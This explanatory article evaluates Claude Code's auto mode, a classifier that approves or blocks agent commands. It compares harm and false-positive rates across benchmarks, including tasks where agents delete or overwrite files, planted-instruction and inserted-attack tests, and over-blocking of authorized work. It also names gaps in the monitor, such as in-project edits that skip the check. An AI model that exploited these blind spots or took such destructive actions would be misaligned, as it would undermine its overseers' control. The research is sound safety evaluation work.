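A command that looks harmless can still do damage, because its effects depend on the code it runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October with 102 tasks in which a project's own tool deleted or overwrote a file it should have left alone. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command. Auto mode blocked the main command in 3.9% of the harmless versions. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% without any approval step, a difference that could be due to chance.

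On SABER, a broader benchmark of 682 coding tasks, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% without approval. That gap is probably too large to be due to chance, but it isn't purely the effect of auto mode, because the runs without approval used different agent software.

Wu and colleagues also replaced both models, using GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna instead of a Claude model as the classifier. Their rates therefore describe auto mode's design more than the product people use.

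The most informative comparison avoids both problems. Wu and colleagues kept Claude Code, the agent and the judging model the same, but replaced auto mode's check with their own, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and judges what the command did. Harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the tasks with twins and from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER. False blocks on the twins fell from 3.9% to 2.0%.

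A stricter version that read the whole conversation but not the command's effects did much worse. It cut harm to 17.6% but blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the harmful and harmless twins use identical commands. Wu and colleagues designed both the alternative and the tasks with twins, and they didn't test the alternative against attackers who adapt to it, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to other settings.

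### Which claims hold up

Anthropic wrote in August that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. It published results for four tests, only two of which included manual review.

| Test | Who ran it | Compares with human approval | Reports false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled actions, March | Anthropic | No | 0.4% |
| Ambiguous tasks, April | Ji and colleagues | No | 19.8% |
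| Planted commands, August | Vendor hired by Anthropic | Yes | No |
| Flagged sessions, August | Anthropic | Yes | No |
| Inserted attacks, August | Apollo Research with Anthropic | No | No |
| Planted instructions, August | Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic | No | No |
| Harmful tools and SABER, October | Wu and colleagues | No | 3.9% |

The best-supported claim is that auto mode stops far more plainly dangerous commands than people who click through prompts. A score of 800 to 6 is too lopsided to be chance, and the other tests don't contradict it. The claim doesn't extend to careful reviewers, because no test included a group of them. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

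Anthropic, Ji and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues used different tasks and labels, but all three also found that auto mode does worst when the verdict depends on exactly what the user authorized or on facts that the classifier doesn't receive. This finding is more useful to an operator than any of the miss rates because it shows which work still needs a person or a sandbox.

False positives are rare only in ordinary coding. Ji and colleagues found that auto mode blocked 9% of authorized actions on low-risk systems and 35% on simulated production systems. Someone who mostly writes code can probably expect a false positive rate closer to Anthropic's 0.4%, but a team that manages live infrastructure should measure its own.

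Auto mode's miss rate differs across the three tests, but all three figures could be right if the tests contain different mixes of violations. Suppose nine in ten real violations resemble the planted commands, of which auto mode missed 11%, and one in ten resembles the ambiguous commands in the April test, of which it missed 70%. The overall miss rate would be 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 70%, or about 17%, the same as on Anthropic's 52 real actions. Nobody has measured the real mix, and the close match is partly luck.

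The figures also come from different versions of the classifier. Anthropic has since added many rules, including one against commands on a shared cluster that affect other users' jobs. That is close to what Ji and colleagues tested, so their 70% may be out of date. Edits inside the project folder still skip the classifier. More people now depend on its decisions because, according to Anthropic's current documentation, new versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode by default on every plan, while earlier versions did so only on some.
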